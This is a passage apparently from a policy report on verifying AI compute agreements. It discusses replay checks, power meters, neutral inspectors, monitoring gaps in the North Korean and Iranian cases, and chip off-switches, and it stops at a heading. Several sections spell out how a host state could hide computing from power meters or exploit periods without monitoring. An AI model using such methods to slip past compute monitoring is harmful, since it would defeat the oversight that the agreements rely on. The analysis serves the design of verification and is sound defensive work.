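Each side also needs chips fast enough to repeat AI work, and the inspector may not trust any of them. Cankaya proposes splitting the job between two machines. A small, simple computer that the inspector trusts sends the inputs to an ordinary AI chip, but not the answer that the host claimed. The chip returns its own result, and the small computer compares it with the host's answer. A rigged chip could repeat the host's answer if it had access to it, but otherwise it has to do the calculation. China could therefore check American data centres with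 Nvidia chips, provided that Chinese engineers built the small computer and no hidden signal passed the answer to the chip.

One side could also control the computers while the other controls the enclosure around them. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes two versions. In one, the host repeats the work inside an enclosure that the inspector controls. In the other, the inspector repeats it inside an enclosure that the host controls, so the inspector's machines can read the host's secrets but cannot send them out.

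Its third option does away with the shared room. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a piece of mathematics by which the host shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data that went into it. This is slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 3,200 checks would keep one chip busy for a month, or thirty chips for a day. Leading models are much larger, and nobody has yet shown how to reproduce exact rounding inside such a proof. Researchers have also found that a "hollow" model can pass some of these proofs cheaply, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

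### Power meters need the replay facility too

Power meters could cover the idle time that the hashes miss. They are also easy to assign to another party, because a meter on the supply line is separate from the chips and the host's software cannot alter its readings. But Kimpson's team found that the readings alone prove little.

The team calculated that a power record from an Nvidia A100 chip cannot rule out hidden computing of up to 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity. This is mainly because the energy used per operation varies. Each calculation on 16-bit numbers uses between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending largely on the numbers involved. The inspector has to accept the higher figure as legitimate, so a host whose declared work uses less energy can use the difference for hidden computing.

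The host also needs free time on the chip. The worst case comes when it declares that the chip is busy 42% of the time. That leaves 58% free, and if the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast, it can reach 2 × 0.58 = 1.16 of declared capacity. Declaring more work would leave less free time, while declaring less would leave less honest work to hide behind.

This is an upper limit, and a real host might not manage every part of it at once. A work schedule the team constructed hid at least 0.41. The limit fell to 0.059 when the team gave the inspector every extra power it considered, including the right to repeat the declared work under the same operating conditions. If that fraction held across 200,000 chips, a host could still hide the work of up to 11,800 of them, enough for what Baker's group counts as large-scale work. The team measured only one chip, using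 its built-in energy counter, and could not fix the chip's clock speed. The exact numbers may therefore change, but the results suggest that power meters are better at limiting a violation than at ruling one out.

The network-tap and analog-sensor layers are less independent than they look. Kimpson and colleagues assume throughout that the declared work really ran, which a meter cannot confirm, and their lowest figure depends on repeating that work. Suppose neutral State C runs the meters and neutral State D runs the taps, but both rely on one replay facility. A coalition that corrupted the facility could defeat both layers. To keep the layers independent, the parties would need separate replay facilities for the meters and the taps, under different control.

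The host will also want to limit what the meters reveal. Researchers have inferred the design of AI models from the magnetic fields around chips, and Kimpson and colleagues cite evidence that a chip's power draw reveals what it is doing. A meter that reported only total energy over an agreed period would serve the same purpose as the information barrier in a radiation detector.

### Pilots

Amodo's pilot on one rack of Nvidia chips uses DiFR, which compares a repeated answer with the original while allowing for rounding differences, so the pilot does not depend on exact replay. The company is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and *memory wipes*, in which the inspector fills a machine's memory with random data so that no hidden program or model can stay there. According to Cankaya, it is studying whether splitters can work on the fastest links inside a data centre. Splitting weakens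 the light, and Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that it is still unclear whether the signal would then need amplifying. He recommends starting with a pilot at a site that only runs finished models.

*Fides*, an open-source software version of a network tap, summarises Amodo's progress second-hand. Of the 17 pieces of engineering work that the approach needs, Amodo reportedly graded four as active, six as not started, seven as not on track and one as uncertain. Those counts add up to 18, so at least one is wrong or overlaps with another. *Fides* covers only the 11 pieces that it identifies as work software can advance without new hardware. The other six require building and testing equipment.

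## Neutral parties and how they are captured or coerced

The third cluster of computers in Cankaya's replay facility is useful only if its owner would report a mismatch honestly, whichever side it embarrassed. In verification, a party that would do so is *neutral*. A legally neutral state may not meet this definition, because it can stay out of every war and still depend on one of the rivals for its trade or its chips.

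A neutral could be a third state, an international body that answers to its member governments, or a private firm that answers to its owners and needs to keep its customers. Each can fail in three ways. In *capture*, the neutral comes to serve one side, usually with the knowledge of some of the people who run it. In *coercion*, someone uses threats or penalties to make the neutral neglect or distort its work. In *infiltration*, someone uses the neutral's staff, equipment or computers without its leaders' knowledge. Honest leaders are a good defence against capture, but someone can still coerce them by threatening their budget or place a spy on their staff.

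Five questions help to show where a neutral is exposed.

| Question | What a bad answer lets someone do |
|---|---|
| Who pays it or owns it? | Give it secret orders or threaten its budget |
| Who appoints and removes its heads? | Pick loyal people and dismiss awkward ones |
| Who houses it? | Restrict its movements or recruit its staff |
| Who supplies its equipment and technicians? | Plant hidden functions and agents |
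| Who can punish it? | Cut off its money, travel or services |

As with independence, the answers depend on who the host is.

### A Swiss firm with secret owners

Crypto AG made cipher machines in Switzerland from the 1950s. More than 100 countries bought them, and the company used Swiss neutrality as a selling point, according to Swissinfo. Some of the machines it exported used encryption that an intelligence service could break with a realistic amount of effort.

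Journalists exposed the company in February 2020, and the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, investigated. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), draws partly on a secret American history of the operation, which the committee considers authentic but sometimes wrong about Swiss details. American intelligence first worked through an understanding with the firm's Swedish owner. In 1970 American and West German intelligence became the firm's joint owners, and the Germans withdrew at the end of 1993.

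Knowing who owned Crypto AG would have exposed the arrangement, but the Swiss federal police investigated in 1994 and 1995 and could not find out. The Swiss foreign intelligence service had had reliable information since autumn 1993 that foreign services owned the firm, and it began collecting technical details so that it could read the weak machines' messages too. Later it did this with American consent. None of the defence ministers who held office before the 2019 disclosures to the government learned of the operation.

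The capture of the firm had therefore spread to part of a neutral state without its ministers knowing. The committee found the cooperation legal. It added that Swiss law still allowed a foreign service to use a Swiss company to spy on other countries, if it worked jointly with the Swiss service. If a Swiss company offered to build network taps for an AI agreement, a careful government would have to ask about the company's ties to Swiss intelligence as well as its shareholders.

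### An inspectorate with borrowed technicians

The Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to verify that Iraq was giving up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM relied mainly on staff whom governments lent and paid, according to the United Nations (2000) plan for its successor.

From 1993, UNSCOM's cameras watched a growing number of Iraqi sites, eventually more than 300. Inspectors drove out to collect the tapes until March 1996, when UNSCOM, with Iraq's consent, began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported in *The Washington Post* that the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in them to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The messages were mostly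 ordinary military traffic of little use to weapons inspectors. The American government did not tell UNSCOM's Swedish chairman, Rolf Ekeus, or his Australian successor, Richard Butler, about the interception. The CIA did tell their American deputy, to help keep headquarters staff from interfering.

Gellman relied on classified documents and anonymous officials. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians constantly took the relays apart and should have noticed anything odd. American spokesmen declined to repeat their earlier categorical denials. The U.S. government had already admitted to a separate operation, requested by UNSCOM, to intercept the coded radio messages of Iraqi security services. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the government passed on the parts that concerned disarmament and kept the rest.

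The inspections had already ended when the press reports appeared. Iraq had banned them in August 1998, and the last inspectors left that December, just before American and British air strikes. But the reports gave Iraq evidence for its long-standing claim that UNSCOM was a cover for espionage. Butler announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term, and in December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC.

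The replacement, UNMOVIC, had a better arrangement for paying its inspectors. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reported that a UN panel had recommended employing inspectors directly wherever possible. Most of UNMOVIC's staff were to be UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. Their budget came from Iraq's oil exports, according to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts*, so no inspecting government could threaten to withhold their pay. In 2002 a British minister told Parliament that UNMOVIC did not even have to inform the British government when it hired British nationals (Hansard, 2002). The panel also wanted dealings with intelligence agencies to be "one-way only", according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, meaning that agencies could give the inspectors information but could expect none in return.

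These rules would not stop a government from secretly recruiting a UN employee or supplying a rigged relay. Inspectors who accept equipment from a member state need to take apart randomly chosen copies of it, as a host would. One-way intelligence sharing also exposes them to fabricated tips.

### Members nominated by each side

Rivals that distrust each other's choice of neutral can each nominate some. The Korean armistice of 27 July 1953 set up a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check that neither side brought in reinforcements or extra weapons. The United Nations Command, led by the United States, nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. Poland and Czechoslovakia were Soviet satellites, but they qualified because "neutral" meant only that a country's combat forces had not fought in Korea (Jonsson, 2006, *The Foundation of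 the MAC and the NNSC*).

Each pair of countries supplied half the officers on every inspection team. This protected both sides from false accusations, because neither could produce a joint finding without persuading someone its enemy had nominated. Each side also had friendly observers on the other's territory.

This arrangement led to deadlock, because the commission had four members and nobody to break a tie. On 12 October 1953 the UN Command asked for an inspection of Uiju airfield in North Korea, where it believed the North had brought in jet fighters hidden in containers. The Polish and Czechoslovak members refused to send a team, and the commission met several times before a team left. The team found no containers, but after the delay this proved very little. The Swiss member asked to see the airfield's logbook to learn whether the fighters there had arrived before or after the armistice,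 and the base commander refused. Czechoslovakia proposed reporting that they had been there during the war, Sweden and Switzerland would not sign, and the commission sent no report. A complaint from the northern side about prison camps in the South had ended the same way.

Sweden and Switzerland, which the UN Command had nominated, did not simply take its orders. They also thought the commission was failing, but they resisted American pressure to walk out because leaving would have damaged their relations with China and the Soviet Union. Both sides obstructed the inspection teams. In the North, teams had to announce checks two hours ahead and could not see original documents. From April 1954 they met similar restrictions in the South.

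On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced it was suspending the inspections. It said it had submitted 1,969 reports on combat equipment while the North had submitted 162, none of which mentioned aircraft. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* records its legal argument that one party to a contract may take a "remedial step" when the other defaults. The teams withdrew in June, and a year later the UN Command also dropped the ban on new weapons, which cleared the way for nuclear-capable weapons in South Korea. The commission survived as a symbol. Czechoslovakia took part until 1993 and Poland until 1995, according to Dodis, a Swiss research centre for diplomatic documents.

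A fifth member would have broken the ties. The Soviet ambassador to North Korea, Ivanov (1955), noted a second-hand report that the Swiss favoured an odd number of members. But under majority rule, whoever chose the fifth member would have decided every dispute, and both sides would have concentrated their pressure on that country. Arbitrators often reduce this problem by having the parties' nominees choose the last member together, but Sweden and Poland might not have agreed on anyone.

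The commission could also have kept its four members and changed what they had to agree on. If any two members could have sent a team, the Polish and Czechoslovak members could not have delayed the trip to Uiju. If each pair could have published its own findings, the Swedes and Swiss could have reported that the commander had withheld the logbook. Governments would then have had two conflicting accounts, which is better than none. As with the alarm rules, an AI agreement could let one side's nominees start an inspection but require a majority to declare a violation. To prevent harassment, it could limit how many inspections each side's nominees could start this way.

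### Budgets, bank cards and email

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague has inspected chemical plants and weapons stocks since 1997. Its treaty forbids its head and staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government. Its first head was José Bustani of Brazil, and in 2000 the member states renewed his term by acclamation.

By early 2002 the United States wanted Bustani removed. It accused him of mismanaging the budget and complained that he had offered his inspectors for work in Iraq despite members' objections. Bustani blamed the OPCW's problems on underfunding. The organisation was carrying out only 55% of its planned inspections that year, according to a State Department spokesman. The United States paid 22% of the budget, and *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger 2002) cites an OPCW official who said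 Washington had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed.

An American motion against him failed in the organisation's executive council in March. The United States then called a special conference of all member states, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The 48 were fewer than half of the 98 delegations, but dismissal required only two-thirds of the yes and no votes. Nobody knows how many of the 48 were worried about his management and how many about the money.

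Bustani appealed to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears staff disputes. According to the tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, the OPCW argued that his dismissal was a political decision that the tribunal could not review. The tribunal took the case anyway. A law-journal *Casenote* says that its judgment "purports to set aside" the dismissal, but the OPCW already had a new head by then.

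Member states need a way to remove an incompetent head, but the treaty did not provide one. Negotiators of an AI agreement could write down the permitted grounds and have a tribunal hear the case before the vote. They could also give the inspectorate a cash reserve. A reserve of one year's budget would last about four and a half years if a member that paid 22% of the budget stopped paying.

The OPCW also had to guard against infiltration. In October 2018 the Dutch government revealed that it had expelled four Russian military intelligence officers in April, after catching them outside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks. At the time the OPCW was analysing the nerve agent used in the Salisbury attack, which Britain blamed on Russia. Russia denied wrongdoing. The Dutch security services stopped the attempt, so choosing a neutral body's host country also means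 choosing who protects it.

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences. Although it is not a verification body, its experience shows that a powerful state can put pressure on an institution it does not belong to. The United States, which is not a member, objects to the court's investigations of Americans and of allies such as Israel. Since 2025 it has imposed sanctions on at least 12 judges and several other officials, according to IO+'s *How U.S. sanctions are luring Europe into a digital trap* (2026).

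US sanctions forbid Americans and American companies to provide services to anyone under them. The United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, on 20 August 2025, and his bank card stopped working within days. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the court, lost credit cards issued by banks in the Netherlands and Canada. The court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, reported losing his Microsoft email account, though Microsoft disputed this. The court replaced its Microsoft office software with a German product and paid salaries several months in advance, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026).

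On 9 October 2026 the United States extended the sanctions to the International Criminal Court itself. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026) reports that they cut the court off from American banks, technology companies and dollars, and give companies six months to wind down their business with it. *US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson, 2026) calls this an ultimatum to the court and its supporters. Temporary American licences still allow some services, including email and web hosting. MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that the Netherlands has discussed using a European Union law that would forbid European companies to comply with the sanctions, and that three judges are suing the American government.

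The court says it will carry on with its work. If it does, the sanctions will have failed to change its judgments, but they could still leave it unable to pay staff or run its computers. The United States could threaten the OPCW's budget because it was a member. It does not fund the court, so it put pressure on the court through its suppliers instead. A powerful state can therefore coerce a neutral body that it does not fund.

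### Candidates for an AI agreement

AI proposals tend to describe a neutral by its job. The table applies the five questions to several of them.

| Candidate | Who has suggested it | Where it is most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral data centre that both sides have checked | *Verification for International AI Governance* | Its chips probably come from one of the rivals |
| A third party's cluster at the host's site | Cankaya | The host houses it |
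| A joint technical body of the treaty's members | The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence | A large contributor can withhold money |
| A global oversight body | The twenty-nation coalition of September 2026 | The United States has not joined and could impose sanctions |
| Neutral bodies that check chip production | Ilhan and colleagues | Manufacturers control access to their factories |

A third state that housed the shared data centre could pay its own staff and choose its own officials, but it would need thousands of advanced chips to check large amounts of work. If it bought them from Nvidia, the American government could refuse the export licence. Buying from Huawei would give China similar influence. The state could buy chips from both companies, but it would still need repairs and software updates from each.

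The two rivals could instead own the data centre together. *Verification for International AI Governance* rates agreements to pool resources as verifiable today, because members of joint institutions can usually see enough to rule out misuse. It says rules on what data centres compute are not yet verifiable, and that making them so would take about five years of serious effort. Joint ownership would therefore reassure both sides about the data centre itself sooner than about the results it produces.

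An international body does best on appointments, provided that both rivals have a say in choosing its heads, but it would then be open to the pressure that removed Bustani. Equal contributions, like those to ABACC, would avoid a single dominant payer, but they would let either the United States or China halve the budget of a joint AI inspectorate by withholding its share.

Private firms could build equipment or run some of the checks. Before giving any firm a decisive role, both governments would want to know its owners, lenders and largest customers, and to be told when these changed. The firm's answers could be false, as Crypto AG's could have been if its customers had asked the same questions, so a firm is safest as a supplier whose products both sides can take apart.

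### Checking the neutral's work

A neutral party need not be trustworthy if others can check its work. Member states can do this with the test-ban data centre in Vienna, and the two rivals can do it with the third cluster in Cankaya's sealed area. Such checks also reduce the incentive to bribe the neutral party, because its cooperation is less useful to the briber.

Crypto AG offers some evidence for this view. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation believes that the company never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities, and notes that the authorities could examine the machines and even influence their design. It adds that this is possible only with suppliers who develop and make their devices in Switzerland. Foreign customers also had the machines, but that did not protect those who received weak ones, and being allowed to check a machine is of little use to a government without specialists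 who can do it.

Checking results also does not protect secrets. UNSCOM's cameras could have sent accurate pictures the whole time its relays were helping American intelligence, and Iraq would have found no discrepancy if it had compared every picture with its own. To catch the spying, Iraq had to find the antennas, and according to Ekeus, Iraqi technicians had ample opportunity to do so.

Rivals often bring in a neutral because one of them cannot be allowed to see the other's data. To repeat every calculation that a neutral made with American model weights, for example, China would need the weights. The two sides can instead check the neutral's computers, software and staff before it receives the data, and compare its results with those of other sealed machines afterwards. Neither check covers the period in between, when the neutral holds the data.

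If deadlock or sanctions stop a neutral from working, it produces nothing to check. The parties could name a substitute in advance, with staff and equipment ready, and make sure it banks and buys its software elsewhere.

The location of the machines may therefore matter more than the nationality of the people who run them. If the data centre is in the neutral party's country, one corrupt technician could copy the host's model weights, and no later check could undo the leak. Cankaya's sealed area at the host's site avoids this risk if the seal holds.

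## The host's power to switch equipment off

Keeping the machines at the host's site protects the host's secrets, but it also leaves the inspector's equipment on the host's territory and usually on its electricity supply. Signing keys and separate owners can stop the host from forging a record alone, but however the parties divide the layers, the host can still cut the power, confiscate a device or send the device's owners home. The parties can only make it harder for the host to do this unnoticed or to benefit from it.

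### What a gap destroys

Inspectors rarely measure everything on every visit. They measure once, then rely on seals, cameras and records to show that nothing has changed, or to count what has. *Continuity of knowledge* means this monitoring has no gaps, so the inspectors can still trust the earlier measurement.

Suppose inspectors count 1,000 rotors, the spinning tubes inside uranium centrifuges, and put a camera on the only machine in the country that makes them. The machine can make ten a day, so if the host switches the camera off for 90 days, it could make 900 more. When the inspectors return, the host shows them 1,000 rotors, but it may have put others elsewhere. The inspectors can now say only that the country has between 1,000 and 1,900 rotors, and they would have to search the whole country to narrow that range.

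A gap in the records of enriched uranium is easier to repair. If the host presents all its containers, inspectors can weigh and sample them and compare the total with the last verified figure, which would at least reveal a shortfall.

Computing done while monitoring equipment is switched off is hard to reconstruct afterwards. Take a forbidden job that needs 5,000 chips for 90 days, or 450,000 chip-days. If the work divides perfectly, a site with 100,000 chips could finish it in four and a half days. The chips would still be in their racks afterwards, and the new model would fit on a few disks. The host could show its logs for those days, but they would not be independent evidence because the host wrote them.

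### North Korea, 2002 and 2009

Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its reactor at Yongbyon, and the IAEA monitored the freeze with seals, cameras and resident inspectors. A storage pond held about 8,000 used fuel rods, from which a state can extract plutonium. In December 2002, North Korea cut the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It later claimed to have reprocessed all the rods, and the IAEA had no way to check how much plutonium it had extracted.

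Inspectors returned in July 2007 to monitor a new shutdown. In September 2008, North Korea had them remove their seals and cameras from the plant that extracts plutonium, and barred them from it. It let them back in October, after Washington removed the country from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. In April 2009, the UN Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch. North Korea ended all cooperation, and the inspectors took down their equipment, left within days, and have not returned.

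### Iran, 2021 to 2026

Iran's government reduced monitoring in stages. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, IAEA cameras watched the workshops that made centrifuge parts. The United States left the deal in 2018, and on 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying it altogether. Just before that, IAEA head Rafael Grossi negotiated a compromise under which the cameras would keep recording, but Iran would hold the recordings and hand them over only if the United States lifted its sanctions.

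The cameras needed repairs and new memory, which required visits that Iran could delay. By September 2021, Grossi was telling the IAEA's Board of Governors that Iran's failure to answer requests for access was "seriously compromising" continuity of knowledge, according to International Crisis Group. On 12 September, Iran agreed to let inspectors service the equipment and replace the memory, with the used memory staying in Iran under joint seal. Western governments then dropped a planned resolution criticising Iran, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. But Iran still kept inspectors out of a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, where sabotage had damaged the cameras in June. Grossi said the agency could not finish restoring its surveillance without access to Karaj, according to The Jerusalem Post.

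In June 2022, as the IAEA's Board rebuked Iran over uranium traces at undeclared sites, Iran removed all the monitoring equipment that the deal had added, including 27 cameras. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency can never restore its lost knowledge of Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors and bellows (both centrifuge parts), heavy water, and uranium ore concentrate.

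Ordinary inspections of declared uranium continued almost daily until 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its work and withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The agency estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. It had verified all but eight kilograms of this material but has not seen it since. The agency had also planned to inspect a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing started, and it still does not know exactly where that plant is.

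Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on steps for resuming inspections, and by 19 November inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites (IAEA 2025). The next day the IAEA's Board passed a resolution demanding regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Since then the agency has reported inspections only at the Bushehr power plant, in June and September. It had no access to ten other declared facilities that the 2025 attacks had not affected, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

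In June 2026, a 14-point memorandum of principles for ending the war raised hopes. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead. But in November, the IAEA again told its members that it could not rule out diversion. On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes on nuclear* (2026).

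Iran has a serious argument that it did not cause this latest gap. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, says that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state outlet Press TV. The inspectors did leave because of the bombs. That doesn't explain why Iran closed sites that had not been bombed, though a government expecting another attack might not want outsiders to confirm what had survived. The argument also doesn't explain why Iran cut monitoring in 2021 and 2022, when negotiations were under way and nobody was bombing it.

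### How silence becomes leverage

An inspector can see when a camera goes dark, but how strongly that suggests cheating depends on how often it happens with innocent hosts. Suppose, for illustration, that a host cheats in one review period out of ten and switches off the camera in half of the periods when it cheats. If cameras fail in 2% of the periods without cheating, there is a 74% chance that a host whose camera goes dark is cheating. If innocent hosts also switch off cameras in another 10% of periods, to bargain or protest, the chance falls to 32%. Hosts that use monitoring as a bargaining chip therefore make it harder to identify the hosts that are cheating.

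A host can also switch off only part of the equipment. The more monitoring remains, the more the host can threaten to cut off. After June 2022, the IAEA could no longer monitor Iran's centrifuge production but still visited its enrichment plants, so governments that wanted to punish Iran had to consider whether it would end those visits too. The threat was credible because Iran cut cooperation around the time of Board resolutions in 2022 and 2025.

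A host can also demand concessions in exchange for restoring the equipment. In September 2021, Iran avoided a rebuke by promising to restore access it had restricted, then withheld part of it. North Korea readmitted inspectors in 2008 after a similar bargain.

### Agreeing in advance what silence means

Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume, as in nuclear non-proliferation, that a party that refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation. They add that an agreement could instead make the refusal itself a procedural violation. Either rule would change what the host can expect at each step.

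| Host's move | With no prior rule | With a prior rule |
|---|---|---|
| Delays a service visit | Blames scheduling while the memory fills up | The visit counts as refused after a fixed number of days |
| Keeps the recordings | Offers them later in return for a concession | The period counts as unmonitored until it hands them over |
| Removes some devices | Threatens to remove the rest | The halls those devices covered must shut down |
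| Expels the inspectors | Waits while other governments argue about its motives | Other parties may drop their own limits after a stated date |
| Invites the inspectors back | Collects a reward | Only ends the penalty |

A written rule is not enough if governments can postpone its consequences. Under the IAEA's Statute, the Board must report a finding of non-compliance to the Security Council. The Board found Iran non-compliant on 12 June 2025, but it put off the report that day and again in September 2025 to give Iran time to change course, according to a statement published by the UK government (2026). It did not report in November 2025 either. In September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The referral concerned the older matter of uranium at undeclared sites, not the fifteen months for which Iran had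 shut inspectors out.

But an automatic accusation could be unjust. If any loss of monitoring data had counted as proof of cheating, Israel could have put Iran in breach by bombing the places where the cameras stood. A rival could likewise put the host of an AI data centre in breach with a cyberattack on the centre's power supply.

Under a no-fault rule, a hall's chips would have to stay off whenever its monitoring was down, whatever the cause, so nobody would have to decide who was to blame. A dishonest host would gain nothing from the time without monitoring. An honest host would lose some computing time, which gives it good reason to fix the equipment quickly. An inspector could still abuse the rule by disabling its own device to halt a rival's research. If three parties each had a device in the hall, the rule could guard against this by requiring a shutdown only when at least two failed.

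Enforcement is difficult because the host could leave the chips running once nobody could see them. An off-switch inside the chips would prevent this, but it would give someone else leverage over the host.

### When the supplier holds the switch

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a switch design that would spread thousands of small security blocks across each AI chip, the approach that Ansari compared with a guarantee processor. The chip would stop unless it kept receiving permission, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place.

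1. Each block generates a fresh random number, and the chip's owner passes it to an authoriser.
2. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old one.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
4. Every operation uses up one unit of allowance. At zero, the block stops doing a small but essential job, such as routing data inside the chip.

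Petrie estimates that a block would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of a chip like the H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. He designed the switch mainly against a secret private project with about a billion dollars to spend, and treats a state that has the chips in its own buildings as the harder case.

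Chip licensing would give the other side a similar power over the host. If a Chinese data centre ran on chips that needed licences from an American company, Washington could halt its work by having the company stop issuing them. The company could blame a network fault, just as a host could blame a broken cable. China's regulator was already worried in 2025 that Nvidia could shut chips down remotely. Beijing would have no such power over American data centres, which use American chips, unless those chips required its signature too.

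Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also enforce an agreement, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. Petrie also wants several parties to hold the keys that sign licences, chiefly so that a thief cannot issue unlimited licences. But his chips stop when no licence arrives, so the parties approve continued operation rather than shutdown, and requiring more signatures makes a shutdown easier. If a licence needed four signatures out of five, any two key-holders could stop the chips by refusing to sign.

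If the host, the inspector and three neutrals each hold a key, requiring three of the five keys to keep the chips running is a reasonable compromise. The host then needs two neutrals to do this, and the inspector needs two to stop the chips. Requiring all five keys would give every key-holder a veto over the host's computing, even though it looks like the most cautious choice.

Petrie suggests licences lasting days, so that a broken connection doesn't halt honest work. But if the key-holders stopped issuing licences when monitoring failed, a seven-day licence would leave the 100,000-chip site with 700,000 chip-days, more than enough for the forbidden job described earlier. A host could also save up its allowance by running its chips lightly for a while, because the allowance counts operations, not days. Shorter licences would reduce the time available for cheating, but they would also give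 the parties less time to settle a dispute before the chips stopped.

A long licence does not protect the host against a power cut, because a chip's allowance returns to zero whenever it restarts. A supplier that wanted to hurt the host could wait for a power cut and then respond slowly to requests for new licences. If someone destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would stop permanently. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places, and using different keys for different batches of chips so that one stolen key unlocks only some of them.

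### Remedies

**Local storage under joint seal** helps if the host cuts the connection but leaves the recorder alone. The inspector can later fill the gap from the recordings, and the seal would reveal any tampering. Iran agreed to this arrangement in 2021 but never handed over the recordings, so the inspectors could not read them. The parties could do better by sending encrypted copies abroad as the equipment makes them and splitting the key between the host and a neutral party. The host could then delay access to the recordings but couldn't destroy them. Anything that happened after the recorder stopped would still go unrecorded.

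When several owners each keep a device at the same site, the host would find it harder to pass off a deliberate shutdown as an accident. If each of three devices fails by chance on one day in a hundred, all three will fail together on about one day in a million, provided that they have separate batteries and connections. Shutting off all three would also offend three governments instead of one. A host that has decided to break the agreement may accept that, and it could still remove all three devices with a single order.

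**Sensors outside the territory** are beyond the host's reach, but they detect less. After June 2025, the IAEA monitored Iran's nuclear sites through commercial satellite pictures. It could see damaged buildings, and in February 2026 it reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium. It could not see what the vehicles carried. Pictures of a large data centre's cooling equipment might show whether the centre was running during a gap in monitoring, so the inspector would at least know whether there was anything to explain.

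Intelligence agencies can also keep watching without the host's permission, but their methods can give the host another reason to keep inspectors out. In November 2026, the United States offered $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work. Iran objected that the money might tempt IAEA inspectors to spy for Washington, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, and Grossi had to write to Tehran promising to protect confidential information.

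## When the parties holding the layers want the same violation

A rule about cameras going dark works only if some government invokes it when one does. If the other layer holders want the same violation as the host, they can accept the host's claim that a cable broke, or watch the violation on working equipment and do nothing. The earlier calculation allowed for this with a 5% chance that all the holders collude, which adding more holders could not reduce. The real chance depends on what each holder stands to gain by speaking up or keeping quiet.

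### Why a rival might stay silent

The argument for giving layers to rivals has four premises:

1. The layer holders are rivals.
2. A holder gains by exposing a rival's violation.
3. Other governments believe the exposure.
4. The gain is worth more than anything the host could offer for silence.

If all four are true, a rival that sees a violation will report it, and a host that expects this has less reason to cheat.

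Rivals usually share some interests. The United States and China compete over AI, but both might like an agreement that restricts everyone else more than it restricts them. Interests also differ within a government. Estache and Martimort, in *Politics, transaction costs, and the design of regulatory institutions*, describe government as many bodies, each with its own constituency, rather than as a single block. A foreign ministry that negotiated an AI agreement might want to expose a breach that its own defence ministry would rather copy.

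A state can also lose more than it gains by exposing a violation. Suppose two states secretly use the same loophole, which is worth 10 a year to each. Either could expose the other and gain 15 in prestige and allied support, but this would close the loophole for both. If it expects the loophole to stay useful for two more years, it gains 20 by staying silent. Both can stay silent without bribing each other or even discussing the subject. A state that is not cheating may also withhold evidence to protect a spy, or because it fears that a scandal would end the agreement.

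Others may not believe a holder that exposes a violation, because everyone knows that rivals gain from making accusations. When Washington accused China of a nuclear test, shared data at least persuaded outsiders that the signal behind the accusation was real. The holder therefore needs records that others can check for themselves, such as readings that several parties have signed.

### What silence sells for

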